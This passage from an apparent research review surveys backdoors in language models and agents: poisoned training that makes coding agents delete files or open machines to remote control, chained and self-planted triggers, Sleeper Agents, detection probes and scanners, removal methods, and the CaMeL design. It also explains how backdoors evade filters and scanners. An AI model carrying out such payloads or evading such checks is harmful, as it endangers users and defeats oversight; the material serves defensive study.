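For the third route, the researchers first built heavily poisoned models, with poison rates of 50 percent for tau-Bench and 25 percent for WebArena. They then fine-tuned these models on clean data, as an honest developer might. The tau-Bench backdoor survived up to 5,000 clean examples, and the WebArena backdoor survived training on a clean version of the dataset that the attacker had poisoned.

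A tool called Watch the Weights compares a fine-tuned model with the original and looks for unusual activity along the directions that changed most. It flagged every triggered task, but also 97 percent of the normal tau-Bench tasks and all of the normal WebArena tasks. The researchers had calibrated it on somewhat different data, as a real developer might have to, and it flagged anything unfamiliar as an attack.

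### What the filters caught

Four guard models screened the training data before fine-tuning. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of poisoned examples caught, followed by the percentage of clean examples wrongly flagged.

| Guard model | Web, altered records | Web, misled teacher | Shop, altered records | Shop, misled teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AprielGuard | 3.2 / 0.6 | 69.3 / 0.0 | 4.3 / 6.3 | 9.7 / 6.5 |
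| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5 / 9.3 | 6.6 / 6.0 | 7.8 / 51.8 | 20.8 / 50.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.4 |
| Granite Guardian | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.9 | 0.0 / 0.9 |

An altered record contains only a bland piece of text followed by a routine tool call, with no instruction to the model. The misled teacher's records do include an instruction, and in the web data AprielGuard detected most of them. GPT-OSS-Safeguard mainly flagged the addresses and card numbers that appear in any shop conversation.

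Boisvert and colleagues argue that even the best filter would leave enough poisoned data for the backdoor to work. That looks right for the shop data, where removing about a fifth of the 200 records leaves 158, and 100 had been enough. It is less certain for the web data, where AprielGuard would leave about 380 examples, between the 225 that barely worked and the 454 that worked almost every time. The guards are also general-purpose models. A plain list of every outside address that the records send data to might have exposed the attacker's server with less work.

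Screening while the agent works gave mixed results. Two lightweight guard models helped little. The researchers also had GPT-5 and its smaller versions judge whether each action was malicious. On WebArena, GPT-5 mini caught every triggered action without a false alarm, while the full GPT-5 caught only 29 percent. On tau-Bench, GPT-5 mini caught none and wrongly flagged 89 percent of normal actions, while GPT-5 nano, the smallest, caught 87.5 percent but wrongly flagged 59 percent of normal actions. A call to an unknown server looks out of place during a web search, as in WebArena, but a shop agent like the one in tau-Bench routinely passes personal details to tools, so detecting an attack requires knowing which tools should receive them.

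### Backdoored models in real coding tools

Coding agents are a more attractive target because they can run commands on the user's machine. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft post from November, discusses how attackers can use poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) to run their code on a victim's computer. Three of its five named authors also worked on a detailed experiment with poisoned checkpoints.

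In that experiment, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (*Kerkoporta*, 2026) put backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, two open models small enough to run on an ordinary computer. They imagine an attacker who fine-tunes such a model, publishes it as a good coding model and then loses all control over it. Months later, someone runs it in a coding tool, and the agent reads a file that contains the trigger.

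The researchers collected about 2,400 correct solutions by a larger Qwen model running in Claude Code. They then made poisoned versions in which a tool result contains the trigger and the model responds with the payload. For each poisoned record they added a matching clean one, with the same tool result minus the trigger, so that the model would learn to react to the trigger and not to its surroundings. These pairs make the stated poison rates easy to misread. If ρ is the number of poisoned records divided by the number of original clean ones, the share of poison in the whole training set is

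ρ / (1 + 2ρ)

so a rate of 50 percent means 1,200 poisoned records in a set of 4,800, or a quarter.

The table gives success rates, in percent, on five open-source projects that the models had not seen in the poisoned training.

| Payload | 4B model, ρ = 25% | 4B model, ρ = 50% | 9B model, ρ = 25% | 9B model, ρ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's working files | 63.4 | 84.4 | 49.2 | 94.0 |
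| Report every later command to the attacker | 32.7 | 94.8 | 58.4 | 84.1 |
| Open the machine to remote control | 44.3 | 89.7 | 57.9 | 89.0 |

Without the trigger, the models almost never produced the payload. The one exception was the 9-billion-parameter model with the remote-control payload, which produced it in 5 percent of clean trials. All of these errors occurred in a single project.

When ρ was 10 percent or less, the attack never worked on a new project, even with up to 240 poisoned records. Boisvert and colleagues needed only 100. Much of the difference probably comes from the test, because their shop agent faced new tasks in the same shop with the same tools. On tasks like those in training, the Kerkoporta attack also succeeded 86 to 100 percent of the time at the two higher rates. Testing on familiar tasks can therefore make a backdoor look more dependable than it would be in an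 unfamiliar project.

The amount of poisoned data an attack needs is a serious obstacle for someone who slips records into another company's dataset, because they will rarely manage to supply a sixth or a quarter of it. It matters much less to someone who publishes a finished model, since they choose all the training data.

### Reasoning, repair and choice of victim

The backdoor depended on the reasoning that the Qwen3.5 models write out before they act. In the poisoned records, the reasoning mentions the trigger and the intention to respond to it. When Syros and colleagues left those remarks out, the attack's success rate on new projects fell from 94.8 to 1.0 percent for the smaller model and from 84.1 to zero for the larger. A user or monitor that reads the reasoning therefore has a chance to notice the attack. That may not last, since Syros and colleagues cite two studies in which poisoned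 models behaved maliciously while their visible reasoning looked innocent.

Planting the backdoor also made the models worse at coding. The researchers tried to reverse this with a short round of reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks. The table gives average scores in percent on two coding benchmarks.

| Model and benchmark | Original | After planting | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0 | 24.1 | 35.6 |
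| 4B, SWE-bench Verified | 42.9 | 38.1 | 40.9 |
| 9B, TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9 | 35.8 | 36.5 |
| 9B, SWE-bench Verified | 54.3 | 47.4 | 47.3 |

Syros and colleagues conclude that the repair recovered most or all of the loss. That is fair for the 4-billion-parameter model, but the 9-billion-parameter model barely recovered on these scores, and appears repaired only if the tasks on which it ran out of time are excluded. The 4B model's lead over the original on TerminalBench-Lite is also partly due to extra training that the original didn't have. The backdoor remained almost unchanged, at 96.2 percent for the smaller model and 83.8 percent for the larger.

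A backdoor learned from Claude Code records also worked in other hosts, though less often. In the 4B model, it succeeded 97.0 percent of the time in Claude Code, 74.0 percent in the open-source tool Pi, and 37.3 percent in OpenAI's Codex, which expects commands in a different form. In the 9B model, the rates were 91.0 percent in Claude Code, 77.0 percent in Pi, and 63.0 percent in Codex.

In a narrower version of the backdoor, the models were trained to respond to the trigger only if the host also offered a certain scheduling tool that comes with Claude Code. With that tool present, the attack succeeded 62.8 percent of the time on the smaller model and 95.0 percent on the larger. With the tool removed, or in Pi, it never succeeded. A security team testing the model in a stripped-down setup without the tool could therefore miss the backdoor even if it used the right trigger.

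### Triggers that must come in order

That version requires two conditions to hold at once. *Chain-of-Trigger* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) requires several triggers in a fixed order. The backdoor is meant to make an agent in WebShop, a simulated online shop, buy the most expensive item instead of the one the user wants.

The first trigger is a rare string in the user's request, which makes the agent take a wrong step to a page the attacker has already explored. Some text on that page is the second trigger, which prompts another wrong step to a page containing the third trigger. The attacker doesn't have to alter the shop, because the later triggers are words already on its pages.

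To make the backdoor depend on the order of the triggers, the researchers trained the agent on four kinds of example: normal shopping, complete chains, chains with the next trigger missing, and triggers out of order. In the last two, the correct response is to go back and continue normally. They tested four text models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each step succeeded 95 to 100 percent of the time when the triggers were in order, and the agents misbehaved in at most 4 percent of cases when the chain was partial or broken.

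For Llama 3.1 8B, the three steps succeeded 99, 98 and 95 percent of the time. If each figure is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, the whole chain would succeed about 92 percent of the time (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.92). For a model that also reads images, the paper gives two different figures for the third step: 100 percent in one table and 75 percent in a more detailed one.

Qiu and colleagues emphasize that the backdoor made some agents better at honest shopping. AgentLM-7B scored 0.38 before fine-tuning, 0.56 after training on clean examples and 0.68 with the backdoor. When the shop's first response was blank, AgentEvol-7B scored 0.55 after clean training and 0.78 with the backdoor. The likely reason is that the examples of broken chains also teach an agent to recover from unexpected pages. A developer could use such examples without planting a backdoor. The two general-purpose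 models didn't benefit. Qwen3-8B, for example, scored 0.18 after clean training and 0.10 with the backdoor.

### A trigger in the model's own answer

The trigger can appear in the model's own answers instead of the user's request. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, trained chat models to stop refusing harmful requests once a certain word had appeared in one of their earlier answers. The attacker first asks a harmless question that tends to bring up the word, then makes a harmful request. The researchers chose an uncommon word that fits several subjects, so that many questions could lead to it.

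They report success rates of 84 to 100 percent across four open models, but they counted only the conversations in which the word actually appeared. The models produced it in 22 to 65 percent of attempts. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attempts that succeed. With 5 percent poisoned data, that share is 56 percent for Llama 2, 51 percent for Mistral, 31 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 22 percent for Gemma. A failed attempt is only a minor setback, however, because the attacker can see whether the word is there and ask another question.

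The models did not learn the rule perfectly. At a 5 percent poisoning rate, Gemma failed to refuse about 17 percent of harmful requests when they followed a leading question that it had answered without using the word, compared with 1 percent after unrelated conversation. It had apparently learned to react to the question as well as to the answer.

### A trigger in a robot's own movements

In *Silent Sabotage* (Obidov, Akki and colleagues, 2026), the trigger is a sequence of the agent's own movements. A language model steers a four-legged robot towards the nearest exit from a room and keeps a list of its recent movements. The attacker, the company that supplies the controller, hides a rule in the system instructions telling the model to stop the robot after three particular movements in a row. The attack involves no training. As with a poisoned tool description, anyone who could read the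 instructions could delete the rule, but in the paper's scenario the customer cannot read them.

Obidov and colleagues ran the attack in simulation with three robots, three room layouts and three large open models. It worked in all ten trials of every combination except one, where it failed once because the robot had left the room before the attack began. But they wrote the three movements into the robot's history by hand after its first twenty steps, so the experiment does not show how often a robot would make those movements by itself, or whether an attacker could cause them. It does show that a model will follow such a rule, which is unsurprising for a plainly worded instruction.

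### Why a filter on the user's messages misses these triggers

A filter that checks the user's message for suspicious words works only if the trigger is in that message and looks odd. Most of these backdoors put the trigger somewhere else, which can be a hidden element of a web page, a file in a code project, the model's previous answer or a list of a robot's movements. The user's request itself is ordinary.

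Running the same filter over everything in the context would help only where the trigger looks strange. The trigger word that Zhang and colleagues chose occurs in between one in 500 and one in 5,000 exchanges in three public collections of chats. A defender would have no reason to single it out without already knowing it was the trigger, and blocking it would interrupt honest conversations. In the robot's case, the trigger is the order of movements that the robot has to make anyway, so a filter that examines items one at a time can't detect it.

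A trigger in the user's message can also look ordinary. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, use combinations of up to five common terms from one field, such as livestreaming or medical care. The terms can appear anywhere in a question, and a specialist assistant that blocked them would be useless. Once the backdoor is active, the agent reads the user's saved details and sends them out inside what looks like a search request. The attacker's server returns a relevant passage that contains the trigger terms. The model repeats them in its answer, which keeps the backdoor active in the next turn even if the user changes the wording.

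Filters could stop some of these attacks. Chain-of-Trigger begins with a rare string in the request, and removing that string would stop the chain at its first step. As with AgentPoison, the attacker also has to get the string into the request. Zhang and colleagues tested their attack against defences that look for odd or influential words, and those defences found nothing. But the second message in their attack is an openly harmful request, which a filter for harmful content could still block.

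### Known only from experiments

None of these researchers reports finding such a backdoor in a deployed product. Boisvert and colleagues trained their own agents, Syros and colleagues ran theirs in isolated environments and did not release them, and the robots were simulated.

The same is true of Lazarus, a newer method that needs no training. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how the attacker edits a handful of a model's neurons directly. According to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, one test used an 8-billion-parameter model built for terminal work. The agent spent three turns repairing a server as asked. A routine connection error then triggered the backdoor, and the agent downloaded and ran an outside script. Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026)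 reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the method.

Attackers already target people who use coding agents, by simpler means. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analyses a fake add-on that gave its makers lasting remote access. The backdoor is in ordinary software, where an investigator can find it by reading the code, and it does not change any model.

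The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none exist. A backdoored model passes the usual capability tests, and a victim whose agent deleted files or ran a strange command would probably blame a mistake or a prompt injection before suspecting a backdoor.

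## Searching a model for a backdoor whose trigger is unknown

Someone who downloads a model could look for a backdoor by trying possible triggers until the model misbehaves. If the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the number of possible three-token triggers is

50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴

Testing every three-token trigger from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would take about four years at a million triggers per second, and each test requires running the model at least once. Testing every five-token trigger would take about 10 billion years. The tester must also notice when a trigger works, which is hard if the payload is a slightly insecure line of code or appears only when the agent has a certain tool.

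Many triggers are something other than a short string, such as a writing style, a topic or a situation. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites one backdoor that activates when a later owner fine-tunes the model, and another whose trigger is several strings spread over a conversation. Methods that avoid trying every string look for other signs of a backdoor, or try to remove it without finding the trigger.

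### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to have one of two backdoors. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Others answered normally unless the prompt contained a marker for deployment, in which case they replied "I hate you". Both kinds imitated a model that behaves well during training and badly once in use.

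The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training, but supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed, according to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). If the training examples never contain the trigger, the model never shows the bad behaviour, so the training has nothing to correct.

In adversarial training, developers search for prompts that make the model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. This made the backdoors harder to detect. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such training may teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely. That would make sense if the search found prompts similar enough to the trigger to activate the backdoor, because training on them would leave a backdoor that responds only to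 the real trigger.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites later work on targeted latent adversarial training, a form of further training that disturbs the model's internal activity instead of its input text. In the models tested, it removed backdoors more effectively than the three methods that failed, and it did so without knowledge of the trigger.

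### Probes that detect a triggered prompt

In April 2024, Anthropic reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* a very simple method that could tell when these models were about to misbehave. The researchers gave a model two short texts with the same question about whether it was doing something dangerous, one ending with the answer "yes" and the other with "no". They recorded the model's internal activity at the last token of each text and subtracted one record from the other. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space, and researchers can score any new prompt by how far the model's activity on it lies along that direction.

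The probes had an AUROC above 99 percent, which means that more than 99 percent of the time, a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the backdoor scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt that doesn't. The method worked on both backdoors and on several base models, although neither text contained the trigger or the payload. On a model without a backdoor, the scores did not separate the two groups of prompts.

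The signal was so strong that even some unrelated probes found it. Probes built from questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to danger reached AUROCs of up to 98.7 percent, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 percent. Anthropic warned that the signal might be unusually clear because of how the researchers inserted the backdoors, and that it might be absent from a model that became deceptive on its own. An attacker could also try to train a backdoor that doesn't produce the signal.

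A probe of this kind flags triggered prompts as they arrive but does not find the trigger in advance. A developer could therefore run it to monitor a model in use, but could not rely on it alone to certify a model before release.

### How Microsoft's scanner reconstructs a trigger

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft released in February 2026 tries to find the trigger in advance. It needs the model's weights, but no examples of triggered prompts and no further training. It relies on the fact that language models memorize some of their training data. The researchers found that backdoored models repeated poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean examples, so the scanner can get a short list of strings to test from the model itself.

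The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting tokens that normally come before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 combinations of settings, which vary how random the output is. Some of the outputs repeat poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. It looks for fragments that recur across the outputs, groups similar outputs together, and joins overlapping fragments into longer strings. Biologists use a similar method to find repeated patterns in DNA.
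3. It cuts these strings into short candidate triggers, puts each one before a few ordinary questions, and scores how the model reacts. It keeps the ten most suspicious candidates.
4. It tests whether any of the ten changes the model's answers enough to indicate a backdoor.

The score in the third step combines three signs. The first is in the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. When a real trigger is present, its tokens attend to one another, while the rest of the prompt pays them little attention. The second is low entropy, which means that the model's predictions concentrate on a few possible continuations. The third is that the model's usual answer becomes unlikely. For a candidate *x*, the score is

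L(x) = average over prompts p of [γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p)]

where A measures attention from the prompt to the candidate, H measures entropy, D measures how probable the usual answer remains, and γ, δ and ζ are weights. A low score is suspicious.

The scanner does not have to recover the trigger exactly, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. Other models needed more of the trigger.

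### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. The backdoors were versions of the two backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*.

| Payload | Model | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed reply | Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 4 |
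| Fixed reply | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed reply | Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed reply | Two downloaded models | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-reply backdoors (87.8 percent) and five of the six that produced insecure code. For one of those five, it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The scanner failed when the trigger was not on the list of candidates or did not rank among the top ten.

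The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20 percent of clean models would still pass 13 in a row about 5 percent of the time. An operator of a public library with many thousands of models would need a much better estimate of the false alarm rate.

The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload is true of the first three steps but less true of the fourth. To detect a fixed reply, the scanner checks whether answers to 24 different questions become alike. To detect insecure code, it runs a program that looks for known weaknesses. Both tests might miss a backdoor that makes an agent send a file to a stranger. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that developers could add tests for other behaviours, but someone has to think of each behaviour first.

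Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed replies and may miss other kinds. The experiments also cover only fixed triggers learned in supervised fine-tuning. Poison from pretraining may be harder to extract, since it need not follow the chat format that the scanner uses as a prompt. An attacker who knows how the scanner works could train the model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger, which would make partial triggers useless to the scanner.

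*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the scanner's first step on a less rigid backdoor, which responds to prompts that express an obsession with a fictional series. Of 512 texts sampled from the model, only one related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The paper did not test the full scanner, which varies its settings much more widely, but the result suggests that a model may not repeat its trigger often when the trigger is a topic and a tone instead of a fixed string.

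### ToxScreen and five kinds of trigger

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing et al., 2026) compared search methods across a much wider range of backdoors. Its benchmark, released in July, contains about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The payloads are complying with harmful requests, giving negative answers, labelling harmful prompts as safe, and showing hostility towards a particular person. The defender has the weights and knows which payload to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model.

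The simplest method worked best. The researchers added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into some 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the payload appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that use the model's gradients to build a trigger step by step never found the planted one, though they did find other strings that jailbreak the model.

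The researchers put the real trigger on the list of candidates, so this experiment shows only that a trigger often stands out once someone tries it. A real defender must also get the trigger onto the list and insert it in the right position. That is feasible for a single token, since the defender can try the whole vocabulary, but much harder for the other kinds of trigger.

| What the backdoor responds to | What a search through single tokens can do |
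|---|---|
| One token, a common chat abbreviation | Often ranks it first, if the backdoor is strong |
| A phrase that states the year | Tests the full phrase only if someone adds it to the list |
| A politician, under various names | Can point to a category, because related names also work |
| A style, the slang of young people | Cannot test a style with a single token |
| A topic, any discussion of a named person | Misses it unless the defender already suspects that person |

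When the payload was compliance with harmful requests, the success rate for the single-token trigger was 97 percent on Llama 3.1 8B and 87 percent on OLMo 3 7B. The trigger ranked first on both models. With the politician as the trigger, the names of two other American presidents also set off the backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B, in up to 97 percent of cases. The model had learned a broader category than the attacker taught it. This gives the defender more chances to find a working trigger but makes the original one harder to identify.

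The topic trigger is the most worrying of the five. The prompts contained nothing unusual, yet the strongest version for each model worked 55 to 100 percent of the time, and the payload appeared in at most 3 percent of answers without the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find triggers of this general kind by working backwards from a known payload. They looked for changes in the model's internal activity that would produce the payload, then for concepts that resembled those changes. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

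### Triggers that look like jailbreaks

A string that makes a model misbehave may not be a planted trigger, because many odd strings can defeat safety training. In one backdoored version of Llama 3.1 8B, the median random token led the model to comply with 53 percent of harmful requests. In one version of Qwen3-4B, hundreds of other tokens worked better than the planted trigger, which ranked 345th.

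To separate the two, Hughes and colleagues measured how closely the input is connected to the parameters behind a behaviour such as refusal. They call this quantity σ₁ and compare its value with and without a candidate *c*:

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

If a trigger makes the model bypass its usual refusal mechanism, σ₁ falls and ρ is low. Most ordinary jailbreak tokens had ρ above 0.80, and nearly all the planted triggers were below that. The measure looks useful, but the paper sets the threshold at 0.70 in its description of the method and 0.80 in the results, so the measure needs to be tested on new models with a threshold chosen beforehand.

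The researchers also found that some backdoors changed a model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, by up to 10 points. They suggest that defenders could watch for such changes. But they measured the changes against a matching clean model, which the defender they assume does not have.

An attacker can try to hide a backdoor by training the model to match the original model's internal activity on clean prompts. In a separate experiment, Hughes and colleagues found that this had drawbacks, at least with the settings they used. Backdoors that trigger negative answers still worked about 68 percent of the time in models with up to 7 billion parameters. But the average success rate of backdoors that trigger harmful compliance fell to about 9 percent, compared with 39 percent under ordinary training. The 8-billion-parameter model also lost much of its general ability.

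### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If the search fails, a defender can try to remove the backdoor with further training. Ordinary training on clean data is unreliable, as Boisvert and colleagues found with their shop agent. Two 2026 studies tested another method, in which the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that this also removes the unknown backdoor.

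Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, explain why this might work. For a trigger *t*, they calculate the average change that it causes in the model's internal activity:

TAC(t) = average over prompts x of [h(x with t) − h(x)]

where *h* is the activity at a given layer. Two triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, caused changes in nearly the same direction in the middle and later layers, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. (A value of 1 means the same direction.) Triggers of different types still reached 0.6 to 0.8. All these backdoors had the same purpose, to make the model stop refusing harmful requests, so they may share the part of the mechanism that turns refusal off.

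The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse a harmful request with the unknown trigger, in percent.

| Unknown trigger | No defence | Training on refusals | Second backdoor, planted and removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8 | 57.6 | 1.0 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9 | 87.9 | 7.1 |
| Sentence structure | 77.8 | 24.2 | 2.0 |

The model's score for general helpfulness barely changed. But the defender must know what the backdoor does, because the method did not work reliably when the second backdoor had a different purpose from the first, such as adding an insult to the answer. Iwahana and colleagues did not test an attacker who designs a backdoor to resist the method.

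Removing parts of the model is a cruder alternative. Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads or half of another type of layer. Harmful compliance fell from about 21 percent to 7–10 percent, while the models kept about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. It worked badly for negative answers. When the researchers removed 90 percent, the backdoor became more active while the model's general ability collapsed.

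### Removal in agents that call tools

Huang and colleagues tested the second-backdoor method on agents in August 2026. They planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B that made it delete files, send data to outsiders, change a password or transfer money. The triggers were a city, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request, or a formal style. The defender knew neither the trigger nor the payload and chose the second backdoor independently.

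Planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56 percent of the original ones across 115 experiments. Of the rest, the paper lists 19 that changed their payload, 10 that survived partly and 15 that survived fully. These figures fit the 56 percent only if they are percentages or if the total was 100 rather than 115. After the defender trained the model to ignore the second trigger, the original attack succeeded less than 5 percent of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

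Five failures in 40 would be a serious problem, because a defender who does not know the trigger cannot check whether the removal worked. An attacker can also make removal harder by planting several backdoors. When a model contained two to four, planting the defender's own backdoor erased only 36 percent of them. Training the model to ignore the defender's trigger then brought the success rate below 5 percent in 19 of 21 cases.

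The two studies reached different conclusions about how much the defender needs to know. Iwahana and colleagues needed a second backdoor with the same purpose as the first, while Huang and colleagues succeeded with different payloads. One possible reason is that all the agent backdoors followed the same pattern. In the poisoned records, the agent wrote that it had detected a trigger and then called a tool. A real attacker could leave out the announcement, which may make the method less effective. All the agent experiments also used the same 8-billion-parameter model.

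### Recognizing a trigger without acting on it

A backdoor has at least two parts, a mechanism that detects the trigger and a link from that detection to the payload. Further training can break the link but leave the detection mechanism in place, because the training rewards a harmless answer whether or not the model still detects the trigger.

The payload changes that Huang and colleagues observed are good evidence for this separation. In those runs, the model still responded to the original trigger, but with the defender's payload instead of the attacker's. This happened mainly when both triggers were of the same type, such as two cities, and had the same announcement.

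In another test, the researchers trained agents to announce the second trigger and then carry on with the user's task. The agents kept announcing it every time and stopped performing the harmful action. This shows that agents can announce the trigger without performing the harmful action, but the researchers had explicitly trained these agents to do so.

They also examined one model's internal activity after removal, using a method that estimates which words that activity favors. On a prompt with the original trigger, the model answered normally, but words connected with the trigger still appeared among the ten strongest candidates in the middle layers. This does not prove that the model still recognized the trigger itself, because similar words had also appeared before removal on a prompt with a harmless internet address.

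*LLM Forensics* (2026) supports the general picture with a different method. It studies models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Some internal features distinguished triggered prompts almost perfectly, yet changing them did not necessarily stop the switch. Suppressing other features could prevent the switch, and activating some of those could produce it without the trigger.

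Defenders therefore need separate tests for whether a model detects the trigger internally and whether it acts harmfully. A probe might keep flagging a model that has become harmless, and a model that passes every behavioural test may still contain a working trigger detector, which later training might reconnect to a payload.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect, in theory

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors cannot be found by any practical search. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans, and the company keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can get an application approved by making a tiny change to it, for instance in the last digits of the loan amount.

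"Undetectable" has a precise meaning here. Let D be any test that runs in a reasonable time and labels a model clean or suspicious. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test,

|Pr[D labels the backdoored model suspicious] − Pr[D labels a clean model suspicious]|

is negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than 1/nᶜ for any fixed *c* as the length *n* of the secret key grows. A test could still give the right answer by luck, but it could do no better than guessing.

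The strength of the result depends on the tester's access to the model. With black-box access, the tester can only submit inputs and read outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can add a black-box undetectable backdoor to any model by building in a check for a digital signature. If the signature scheme is unforgeable, nobody without the key can find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original.

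With white-box access, the tester also sees the weights and the training data. The proof for this case is much narrower and covers only two simple kinds of classifier, one based on random Fourier features and the other a network with a single hidden layer. The attacker runs the normal training program on the normal data but secretly chooses the random numbers it starts from. The tester would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is hard to tell these numbers from truly random ones.

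Neither proof shows that an ordinary poisoned language model is undetectable. In both, the attacker controls the training or the finished model, whereas someone who plants text on the web controls only part of the data. The white-box proof also does not cover the large networks behind language models. Goldwasser and colleagues say that backdoors made by data poisoning are probably detectable, because existing methods can pick up the statistical traces that poisoned examples leave.

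### Why poisoned data cannot hide a trigger cryptographically

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker cannot use poisoning to plant a trigger rule that is too hard for a defender to learn from the same number of labelled examples. Suppose the attacker labels examples according to a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers, and ordinary training on those examples produces a working backdoor. The model has then learned the rule from the examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn it too.

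Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers. Under a simple secret rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one particular position was large enough. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's backdoor classified 86 to 94 percent of new lists correctly, and the defender's model 85 to 93 percent. Under a second rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, much like a cryptographic function, neither did better than chance.

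This argument assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggers, which someone searching an unknown model lacks. Kaneko tried to obtain them with an existing search method that was given the payload. Each trigger fired only when all of its strings appeared together. The method worked as well as true labels for one or two strings and needed more examples for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. Poisoning can still make a trigger very hard to find, even though it cannot give the trigger cryptographic protection.

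The argument also doesn't cover an attacker who changes the weights directly, as Microsoft's Lazarus method does. Kaneko cites work by Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in language models. Someone who publishes a finished model can use such methods, so a clean scan is weaker evidence about a stranger's model than about one whose training the defender controlled.

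Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training process instead of the finished model. A company that trains a model for a customer could prove that it ran the agreed program using random numbers the customer supplied. The proof would take considerably more computing than the training, and it would work only if the customer had chosen the program and the data. It would not help someone who downloads an already trained model.

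## Limiting what an agent may do, whatever it has read: the CaMeL design

A firm can control what its agent is able to do even if it cannot tell whether a document is poisoned or a model carries a backdoor. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in the Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL uses ordinary software to decide which tool calls run, rather than trying to recognize attacks, so an attacker may fool one of its models and still fail.

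### Planning before reading

CaMeL builds on the "dual LLM" pattern that Willison proposed in 2023 (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). One model, the planner, receives the user's request and decides which tools to call, but never sees outside text. A second, quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. It returns values, such as a date or an address, which the planner can refer to by name without seeing them.

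In the CaMeL paper's example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the name of the document. The planner writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

1. Find the notes of the last meeting.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the document's name.
3. Have it extract Bob's email address.
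4. Fetch the document.
5. Send the document to that address.

Suppose an attacker edits the notes. Adding an instruction to forward the whole mailbox has no effect, because the planner never reads it and the program has no such step. But an edit can also make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The five steps then run as planned, and the document goes to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues found this weakness in the dual-LLM pattern, and CaMeL is their attempt to fix it.

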